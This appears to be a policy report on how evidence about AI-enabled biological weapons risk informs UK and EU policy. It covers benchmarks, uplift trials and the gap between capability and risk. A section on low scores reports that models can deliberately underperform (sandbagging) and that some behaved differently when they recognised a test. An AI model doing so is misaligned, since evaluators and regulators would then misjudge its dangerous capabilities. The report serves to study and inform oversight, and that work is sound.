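# How evidence on AI-enabled biological weapons risk informs UK and EU policy

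## What do policymakers need to know about AI and biological weapons?

A biological weapon is a virus, bacterium or other organism, or a toxin taken from one, used deliberately to cause illness or death. Such weapons have stayed rare. Most states have renounced them by treaty, and most private groups that tried to make them failed. Since about 2022, researchers and governments have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) could change this by giving would-be attackers expertise they used to lack. The UK and the EU have both begun to respond, relying on evidence that is incomplete and disputed and can quickly go out of date.

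The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with 189 member states, came into force in 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. As Sundaram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, explains, the ban depends on purpose rather than on particular organisms or techniques, so a weapon made with the help of AI is already illegal. Enforcement is weak because the Convention has no verification system, so no standing inspectorate checks whether members comply. CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, nevertheless counts it as an underlying success that biological weapons did not spread over the past half-century as many commentators had feared.

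Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are near the end of a four-year negotiation on strengthening the treaty. Procedural deadlock kept them from adopting a substantive report at the end of 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They met again in August 2026, with compliance and verification among seven topics under discussion. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that they then had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027. For now, national governments and the EU make the decisions about AI models.

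### Why biological weapons have been hard to make

To carry out a biological attack, an attacker has to obtain an organism, grow it, produce enough of it, turn it into a working weapon, and release it. Failure at any stage can end the attempt. A briefing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) attributes the failure of most non-state attempts to this complexity.

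Many of the stages also need tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A person who has only read the instructions often cannot tell by eye when cells are ready for the next step, as a trained biologist can. The most discussed case is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to the relevant written protocols, but he still failed at the laboratory work. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argues that if what he lacked was someone to explain what had gone wrong and what to try next, an AI tutor might have filled that role. It was unclear when Sandbrink wrote how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is, and people still argue about it.

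States had far more money and staff than any cult, but their biological weapons programmes also had difficulties. Secrecy made it hard for the Soviet and Iraqi programmes to coordinate large teams. The United States left the weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they did not keep well and might have harmed its own troops. Part of the historical restraint therefore came from doubt that the weapons were useful. Better technology could reduce that doubt as well as the technical obstacles.

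Sundaram calls the move from a computer design to the physical world "a significant pinch point", since any design needs repeated real-world testing, and thinks a chatbot's list of instructions is unlikely to be enough to produce a usable weapon. But Sundaram does not treat this barrier as permanent. Laboratories are standardising and automating their work to make it safer and more efficient, and AI-assisted training is improving. Both trends could reduce the advantage that hands-on experience now gives.

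### Two kinds of AI and two worries

"AI" in this debate covers two different kinds of system. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, handle many kinds of task. In biology, they can explain a concept, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. Biological AI tools are specialised models trained on biological data, for example to predict the shape of a protein or design a new one. Both kinds are dual-use, meaning they can be used for beneficial or harmful purposes, and the abilities involved are mostly the same.

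Sandbrink's 2023 article distinguished concerns about general-purpose models from concerns about biological AI tools. General-purpose models make existing knowledge easier to find and use, so they may let more people attempt an attack. Biological AI tools may increase the worst harm that already skilled actors could do, by helping them design biological agents that are more dangerous than any found in nature, or predictable enough to interest a state. Much of the later literature keeps this distinction, usually using the terms "lowering barriers" and "raising the ceiling".

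Chatbots and biological design tools raise different practical questions for policymakers. Researchers assessing chatbots need to know what novices, people with little or no laboratory training, can do with them, while assessing biological tools requires expert judgement about the frontier of biological design. The developers also differ. When Sandbrink wrote, a small number of companies built the leading general-purpose models at great expense, while universities and firms often released biological tools for anyone to download. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, concludes that these tools will probably need their own policy response. Sundaram cites a 2025 finding by the US National Academies that such tools, however advanced, do not necessarily make it easier to turn a digital design into a physical organism.

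The distinction between general-purpose AI models and biological tools is becoming less clear. Many biological tools are hard to use because the user has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, write some code and interpret a technical output. AI agents, which are general-purpose models set up to plan and carry out tasks with other software, can do a growing part of this work. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, explains that an agent can lower the barrier to misuse without advancing biology, by reducing the expertise a person needs to use existing tools. An agent and a tool together may therefore pose a risk that tests of either one alone would miss.

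Experts also disagree about who would gain most from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that lone actors mainly gain information and still struggle with the physical work, while organised groups can pool their skills to act on what they learn. States may gain least relative to their existing capabilities, but a small improvement to a well-equipped programme could matter more than a large improvement to an amateur's.

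### How the question reached governments

Two academic demonstrations did much to start the debate. In 2022 researchers used an AI model built for drug discovery to look for toxic molecules instead. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, some known and some new. The work was in chemistry rather than biology, and it produced only a list on a computer. Sundaram notes the objections that plenty of toxic substances were already known and that the model ignored practical matters such as stability. The demonstration did show how little effort it could take to redirect a beneficial tool.

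The second came in June 2023 from a classroom at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics. The chatbots named candidate pathogens and suggested how a person might obtain them. The exercise attracted a good deal of attention, but it did not show whether chatbots were more help than a search engine, because nobody measured what similar students could find with one in an hour. Sandbrink wrote the same month that help of this kind might also be available on the internet, and described the risks as "still largely speculative".

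By the autumn of 2023 the subject was on the agenda of heads of government. On 26 October the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper, ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first international summit on AI safety. According to the government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the paper's sources included intelligence assessments, so outsiders could not check all of its evidence. Its section on biology is short and cautious. It reports that experts disagreed about the size of the risk, that the effect of current systems was still limited, and that nobody could yet tell whether the models added anything to web search, because the studies had not controlled for what people could find that way.

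Six days later a roundtable at the summit, chaired by Canada's innovation minister, reached a firmer conclusion. According to the chair's summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated actors to carry out attacks, including the design of biological or chemical weapons. That may have been true, but the government's own paper had just explained that no study had measured the difference between what people could do with a model and without one. The same summary said that understanding of the models and their risks was at an early stage.

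The Bletchley summit did produce ways to get better evidence. The UK had just announced its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The governments at the summit also commissioned a recurring scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*. Its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts and still found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall level of biological risk.

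### Capability, uplift and risk

Much of the confusion in 2023 came from treating four different quantities as one.

- Capability is what a model can do on a task, whoever is using it.
- Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with AI, compared with the same person using other resources such as the internet.
- Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to what would exist without it.
- Overall risk is the total, from every source, AI included.

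Suppose a chatbot scores 95 per cent on a written examination for locksmiths. This score demonstrates a capability, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot helps anyone open a lock. The same person could have watched free videos instead, and picking a lock depends on a sense of touch that no written examination measures. To find out whether the chatbot helps, someone would have to give locks to one group with the chatbot and another with only the videos, then count how many each group opened.

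Suppose the chatbot group opens twice as many locks. That is uplift, but it is not evidence of more burglary. The marginal risk may be close to zero if burglars in the town mostly climb through open windows, or if hardly anyone who learns to pick locks wants to rob a house. The overall risk also depends on other changes. Burglary could fall that year because households bought better alarms, even though the chatbot made it slightly worse.

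Overall risk and marginal risk are easy to confuse when they appear as numbers. If, hypothetically, the yearly chance of a serious biological attack were 2 in 1,000 without AI and 3 in 1,000 with it, the overall risk would be 3 in 1,000 and the marginal risk 1 in 1,000. It would be correct to say both that AI had raised the risk by half and that two thirds of the risk had nothing to do with AI. Batalis emphasises the second point in *AI and Biorisk*, arguing that a government that looks only at AI may neglect older gaps in biosecurity that it could close anyway.

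A trial that finds no uplift does not prove that AI adds no risk. Sandbrink points out that more people may try to make biological weapons if they merely believe AI has made it achievable, and more attempts raise the chance that one succeeds.

Usage also varies between the original studies. Chan and colleagues define "capability uplift" as the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise, which is closer to "capability" as used here. They also state that the risk depends on who the user is, what that person intends, what equipment and materials are within reach, and which safeguards are in place. A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models) measures none of these.

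### From a test result to a policy

A fully evidenced policy decision would be the last of five steps. First, developers and bodies such as AISI test what a model can do. Researchers then run trials to measure human uplift, meaning whether people achieve more with the model than with the internet alone. Analysts combine those findings with assumptions about how many people would attempt an attack, how far they would get and how much harm would follow, to estimate the risk. Because models keep changing, someone must then project that estimate forward. Finally, ministers, legislators or regulators decide what to do.

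Most of the evidence concerns the start of the chain, because tests of AI models are fairly cheap while trials with people are slow and expensive. A realistic trial could also break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers usually substitute harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Information about what states are doing with AI is often classified. Bengio and colleagues say the main gap is in getting from demonstrated capabilities to estimates of risk.

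Evidence on AI and biological weapons becomes less reliable as it ages. At a meeting of more than 50 specialists convened by the Federation of American Scientists in June 2025, one participant remarked that the research then shaping policy had been published in 2024 and used models created in 2022. A null result that old offers little reassurance about a current model, but it is not evidence of danger either. The Federation advised against overconfidence in either direction, because impressive answers from a model do not prove real-world capability and current obstacles may not last.

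Even with a good estimate of the risk, policymakers would still have to decide when to act. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, faces this dilemma, as does any minister who reads AISI's results.

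In 2025 several major developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon. The companies went almost directly from test results to a decision about safeguards. This kind of precaution does not require an estimate of the risk, only a judgement about whether it would be worse to add safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary or to release a model without safeguards it needed.

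## How well do AI models do on tests of biological knowledge?

Leading general-purpose models now outscore PhD-level biologists on many of the written tests that governments and developers use to look for dangerous capabilities. These tests were part of the evidence behind the extra safeguards introduced in 2025. A computer can give a new model hundreds of questions and mark the answers without any laboratory work. The scores measure the model's capability, but they don't measure uplift, which is how much the model would help a person do the work.

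### How researchers build and mark a test

The simplest biology benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, several of the multiple-choice benchmarks that AI companies use come from LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory protocols, biological sequences and scientific figures. A computer can mark the answers instantly, but a model may find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones, and chatbot users rarely supply a list of options. AISI therefore relies more on open-ended questions, which models typically answer in 100 to 400 words.

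*Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how AISI writes test questions. The writers start from a risk they want to understand and a layperson or specialist who might ask about it. They try to phrase each question as that person would, though the questions often sound like exam questions. They also avoid questions that a simple internet search would answer or that a model could have memorised from its training data. Each question has marking guidance that defines correct, partly correct and incorrect answers, and the team usually runs two or three rounds of trial answers before settling the wording.

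A model's score of 60 per cent means little unless we know how people score on the same questions. Experts with plenty of time and web access give something close to an upper bound on human performance, while hurried novices are more like ordinary users without AI. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when people were paid a fee for every answer and a bonus for each correct one, some typed a brief wrong answer to any question that looked too hard and moved on. Paying people this way would also make the human baseline too low, so models would look better than they should.

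Marking open-ended answers by hand is slow and expensive, so AISI has a second language model apply the marking guidance. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied automated marking at RAND, a US research institute, for the same reason in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. AISI checks its automated marker against human experts, typically on 50 answers when testing a much stronger model or a new family of models. It measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when markers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. AISI's finished question sets usually reach 0.75 to 0.90, which is good enough to compare averages, though some individual answers will still get the wrong mark.

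### AISI's results

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of testing and more than 30 AI systems. Its two main question sets, which AISI keeps private, cover biology and chemistry. Each contains over 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with PhDs or equivalent professional experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models first outscored these experts in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry in the third quarter of that year.

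AISI reported that by 2025 models exceeded its expert baseline in biology by "up to 60%". This figure is relative to the experts' score of 38 per cent, so the best model scored about 61 per cent, not 98 per cent. The models of 2022 fell 40 per cent short of the experts, which by the same calculation is a score of about 23 per cent.

The gap between models and people was wider on troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment went wrong. Sandbrink suggested that Aum Shinrikyo's scientist might have lacked this kind of help. Experts scored 44 per cent on the biology troubleshooting questions, while the most advanced models scored about 84 per cent, almost 90 per cent more than the experts. One model had outscored the experts in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every frontier model that AISI tested could do so.

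AISI also wrote troubleshooting questions with photographs, such as a dish of bacterial colonies, and phrased them as a novice might. Until shortly before the report, a PhD student from a relevant laboratory would have given much better advice than any model. Models first beat the experts in mid-2025, on tasks where the experts scored 42 to 64 per cent.

A protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure, takes a human expert several hours to write. AISI set models protocol-writing tasks in bacteriology, virology and chemistry and scored the results from 1 to 10. Protocols that scored below 5 lacked at least one essential component and could not have worked. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI then had some of these tested in a laboratory and reports that, for the protocols selected, a good score corresponded to a procedure that people could carry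 out. Using a model as well as the internet gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with using the internet alone.

Models did worse at designing plasmids, the circular pieces of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. With web search and biology software, they could retrieve the necessary sequences from online databases, even when the instructions did not say which sequences to look for. But they struggled to complete the design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

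### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known outside test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, many about problems that virologists usually learn to solve through experience. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential but left out overtly hazardous material. In the test's multiple-response format, a model has to select all the correct options to get a question right. Epoch AI notes that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent, even though they answered questions in their own specialities.

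An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cited a finding that models could troubleshoot virology protocols better than 94 per cent of the experts tested. This figure shows how models ranked against the experts, who did not score highly themselves, so a model can outscore all of them and still get many questions wrong. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored 52 per cent, which was higher than any expert's score.

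SecureBio has built further tests modelled on the VCT, and one on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.5 scored between 52 and 65 per cent across these tests and the VCT, scoring highest on the test about pathogens of high concern.

| SecureBio test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 score | Questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, including images | 52.0% | None |
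| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | Very rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | 4.9% |

SecureBio often gives each expert only some of the questions, so comparisons with individual experts can be based on very few answers. The one expert who beat GPT-5.5 on World Class Biology had answered two questions. The average across all the experts is a more reliable comparison, and GPT-5.5 scored more than double that average on the VCT.

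### Which tests still separate the models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, together with Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two reports a VCT score of 58 per cent for Mythos 5.1, compared with 55 for Claude Opus 5 and 59 for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had recently changed the software it uses to run the test. With the old software, Opus 5 had scored 59 per cent and Mythos 5 had scored 56, so the order of those two models depended on which software was used. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful. All of these scores are also so far above the company's threshold for a notable result, the experts' 22.1 per cent, that passing it is no longer informative.

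Two longer virology exercises, in which a model has to design a complex process from start to finish, gave similar results. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Models have probably improved at long computer-based tasks since AISI's plasmid tests, although the exercises are too different to compare directly.

On another test, which combines plasmid design with synthesis screening, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets. The test's automatic marking can pass a design that would not work in biology and fail one that might, so the low score is weak evidence that the model lacks this ability. Anthropic plans to retire the test.

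Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, looked for saturation using item response theory, which examiners also use on tests for people. The method estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on a single scale. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is ability and d is difficulty.

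Suppose two models are two units apart on this scale. On a question midway between them, the weaker model would succeed 27 per cent of the time and the stronger one 73 per cent. On a question three units below the weaker model, they would succeed 95 and 99 per cent of the time, and researchers would need hundreds of attempts to tell them apart. A benchmark full of easy questions can therefore hide a large improvement.

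Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks had stopped being informative by August 2026, but that some harder ones still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in those harder tasks, which researchers think are the most relevant to real-world risk. A policymaker who saw only an overall average could therefore conclude that progress had slowed, even though models were still improving on these tasks. Scores close to the maximum also distort trend lines, since no model can exceed 100 per cent.

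Developers have responded by writing harder tests. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, argues that most biology benchmarks ask narrow questions that test only knowledge. It presents 750 expert-written tasks meant to resemble real research, where the question itself may be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* explains that a model passes a task if it earns at least 70 per cent of the available credit, and that a separate score records partial success. The pass rate depends on the chosen threshold, so a model that improved from 60 to 69 per cent on every task would still pass none.

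Anthropic also tests models on unpublished data, which a model cannot have seen in training. With Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, it gives models measurements of some RNA sequences and asks them to predict the results for others and design better ones. Dyno had already given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of that group on prediction and above the 75th on design. The task tests skilled analysis and is much closer than a quiz to what a research team would use a model for, although it takes place entirely on a computer.

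### What a written test leaves out

A benchmark presents a model with clear questions, usually one at a time. In 2026, RAND studied a more realistic setting by testing whether seven AI agents could choose and operate specialised biological tools. According to a summary in the research digest *Five things (July 2, 2026)*, many of the agents were right about 80 per cent of the time when asked which tool performed a stated function, but all of them were less accurate when the same question came up within a realistic piece of biological work. Agents that failed to operate a tool had usually mishandled the data or got a step wrong, and rarely lacked the necessary knowledge.

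Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 before its release found faults that would be hard to detect from its benchmark scores. It made order-of-magnitude errors in scaling up a process, supplied figures that turned out to be guesses, and proposed plans that ignored limits on laboratory space and staff. It was also too optimistic about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. This seriously limits what can be inferred from a score about the model's use to novices, who most need the help but are least able to tell when it is wrong.

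These tests do not measure hands-on skill at all. The VCT includes questions about tacit knowledge, but only knowledge that someone could put into words to write the question and mark the answer. AISI's photograph questions are closer to lab work because the user can show the model what has happened, but they assume that the user has noticed something that needs explaining and taken a useful picture of it.

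A model may also score highly because it has memorised answers to test questions that appeared in its training data, which is why AISI and SecureBio try to write questions that nobody can look up. A model can also lose marks for correct answers if the answer key is wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by FutureHouse, the research organisation behind LAB-Bench, that about 30 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular general benchmark, were probably incorrect.

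### Why a score can be too low

Testers can underestimate a model if they give it poor instructions, inadequate software tools or too little computing time. In cyber security, AISI found that two weeks of work on one model's tools and instructions raised its score by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests (train them further on a particular kind of task), and it does not always build special tools for them. It accepts that it may therefore be underestimating what a determined attacker could achieve.

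Safeguards can also cause tests to underestimate a model's knowledge, because the model may refuse questions it could answer correctly. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions in SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, yet it did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Counting refusals as zero would give it a misleadingly low score. Excluding them could also distort the result, since the questions it answered may be easier or less sensitive than those it refused.

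SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same company because of interference from safeguards, although the overall trend is still upwards. To avoid this interference, developers test versions of their models with few or no safeguards. Anthropic did so for the VCT and the longer virology exercises, and found that even this version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed.

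A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when instructed to, and AISI found that its detection methods became less accurate on a complex task. AISI so far has no evidence of a model sandbagging without being told to. An automated check of more than 2,700 records from its past tests found no written reasoning about intending to underperform, though in a few cases a model recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently.

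That check would miss a model that did not write down its intention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on a related behaviour, in which a model reasons about how its answer will be graded or rewarded. The possibility of deliberate underperformance is a reason to keep checking low scores, but at present refusals and poor prompting are more likely explanations, since testers see both regularly.

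### What a low score can rule out

Most of these criticisms do not apply to a more modest use of benchmarks, which is to identify skills a model lacks. If making a weapon requires a certain skill, and a model cannot show that skill on a simplified test under favourable conditions, it is unlikely to supply the skill in practice. Anthropic similarly describes its RNA test as an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". A low score could save a government or company the expense of a trial with people, although a high score would prove little by itself.

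A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the skill tested is necessary and the testers got the model's best work. In 2025, AISI's plasmid result was some reassurance that a model could not do the whole design alone, but much less reassurance about a trained biologist, who could have the model find the sequences and then arrange them by hand.

Outsiders also need to know how a test was run before they can trust a low score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about such tests. The three reports were among the most detailed available, but each developer had still left out some information.

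As scores rise, benchmarks can rule out fewer risks. Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training. It says it cannot be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 crosses that threshold, but that test results no longer justify assuming that it does not. It concluded that the model falls short of a higher threshold, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It based this conclusion largely on reports from people who had worked with the model and found its original ideas weak and its strategic judgement poor.

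## Does AI help people do biological work they could not do before?

Researchers measure uplift in trials that compare people who have AI with similar people who don't. So far the results differ sharply between computer work and laboratory work. Novices with AI do much better than novices with only the internet at answering difficult biology questions and writing laboratory protocols. But in the one large trial where novices did the laboratory work themselves, about 6 per cent finished the main tasks whether they had AI or not. That trial was too small to detect a doubling of the completion rate, and it used models from mid-2025, which are now more than a year old.

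### How an uplift trial works

Uplift trials are designed like medical trials. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to two groups, so neither group should start out more talented or motivated. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use AI. Everyone attempts the same task. An assessor then checks each result against a standard the researchers set beforehand, without knowing who had access to AI.

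The 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had no internet-only group for comparison. Setting the standard before a trial also matters, because a trial produces many numbers, and researchers who chose among them afterwards could usually find one that suited their argument.

Choosing a harmless stand-in task of the right difficulty is hard. If most of the group with only internet access succeeds, AI has little room to raise the success rate, and if nearly everyone fails, there are too few successes to compare. Laboratory trials have had both problems.

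### The first trials asked for plans

Two trials published in 2024 tested planning on paper. In a RAND trial by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two chatbots. People with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only group, and people with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it. The participants used public versions of the chatbots, which refused some requests.

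OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students, using a research version with weaker safeguards to reduce refusals. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. These gains were not statistically significant either. The larger gain for experts weakly suggests that AI helps most when people know enough to judge its answers, but the study was too small to establish this. Both studies tested models that are now about three years old, so they provide little evidence about current ones.

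### On a computer, novices gain a lot

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader computer-based trial by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. In the trial, 57 biology novices worked on questions and exercises from eight benchmarks. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one longer exercise. Some exercises allowed up to 13 hours. People with AI could consult several leading models from early and mid-2025 and compare their answers.

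Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, novices without AI 5 per cent and expert virologists 22 per cent. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41 per cent, novices without AI 10 per cent and experts 31 per cent. On standard molecular biology, experts scored higher than novices with AI, by 33 per cent to 25. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the experts, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

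AI made no clear difference on a long virology design exercise, where people without it scored 58 per cent and people with it scored 53 per cent. The researchers gave every participant the published paper that the exercise was based on, and they suspect this removed much of the searching that AI would otherwise have helped with. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

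Models working alone often outscored novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49 per cent, almost twice the score of novices with AI. About 83 per cent of the AI users tried to check what the models told them, and people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. So benchmark scores can overstate what a novice will achieve with a model, but the gap may narrow as people get used to working with AI.

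The trial has other weaknesses. All the written answers came from ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random. Some participants found questions from two of the benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped using one of those benchmarks early. The researchers also report that about 90 per cent of AI users showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, but they inferred this from what people wrote, which is not a direct test of the safeguards. None of this seems likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 5 and 28 per cent.

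### Why 4.7 times the odds is not 4.7 times the chance

Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is roughly three and a half times as high. They describe novices with AI as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The difference between odds and probability matters much more for AISI's best-known result, that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recreating a virus.

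Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If, for illustration, 20 per cent of the internet-only group wrote a feasible protocol, their odds would be 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175 for the group with AI. The chance of success equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so AI would have raised the success rate from 20 per cent to about 54 per cent (1.175 ÷ 2.175). Multiplying 20 per cent by 4.7 would wrongly give 94 per cent.

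How far the two calculations differ depends on where the internet-only group starts.

| Success rate without AI (illustrative) | Success rate with 4.7 times the odds | Times as likely to succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 9% | 4.4 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

AISI's report does not give a success rate for either group, so readers cannot tell which row is closest to the truth. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20 per cent of people succeeded without AI, that interval would mean that between 41 and 66 per cent succeeded with it.

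Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported a change in odds as a change in probability, telling readers that AI made it "almost five times more likely" that a non-expert could write a feasible protocol. That figure would be about right if very few people in the internet-only group had succeeded, but much too high if many had. The article also said that AISI had tested this ability in a laboratory. AISI tested people on writing protocols, then had a selection of the protocols checked in a laboratory. AISI could prevent both misunderstandings by publishing the two groups' success rates.

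### Developers' trials with experts

In Anthropic's early pre-release trials, for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, small groups of novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues point out that previous trials of this kind had only about eight to ten participants. In results Anthropic published in March 2025, before Claude 4, even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. People with Claude 4 did noticeably better than people without it, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards.

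Later trials recruited people with PhD-level training in biology. Those using Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost twice as high as an internet-only group on a written exercise about reconstructing a virus. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 people, those with the model earned 64 per cent of the available marks for their plans, compared with 37 per cent for those without it. Anthropic judged that none of the plans was fully workable. A company has a commercial reason to find that its product adds little danger, so its reports of a large effect deserve some weight. However, the trials assessed only written work, and no one carried out the plans.

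### What happened in the laboratory

The first public laboratory trials were very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten staff with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. In groups this small, a difference at least this large in favour of AI would occur by chance about one time in four, even if AI had no effect.

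After second attempts, the AI group had four successes out of five. The paper gives the other group's final total as three, but the individual results it describes add up to two. Scientists also helped anyone who got stuck, so the totals do not show what people could have done alone. The researchers' observations are more useful than their counts. An earlier version of the system, which could use video and speech, repeatedly told people to press a red button that their machines did not have. The final version gave better advice, but people lost time reading its long answers.

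Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail where AI helps and where it fails. That would be a good way to learn how uplift happens, but it would be less helpful to a minister who needs to know how large the uplift is.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial designed to measure how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers ran it for a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and two philanthropic bodies. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI and 76 to a group with only the internet. They worked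 alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

The researchers told participants what to produce but not how. They had to find a procedure, work out which equipment they needed and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The control group's devices blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, and neither group could message anyone for help.

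Participants had three core tasks that represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. They also had a warm-up task, measuring tiny volumes of liquid, and an extra task, measuring RNA. The nonprofit Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the share of each group that succeeded.

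| Task | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
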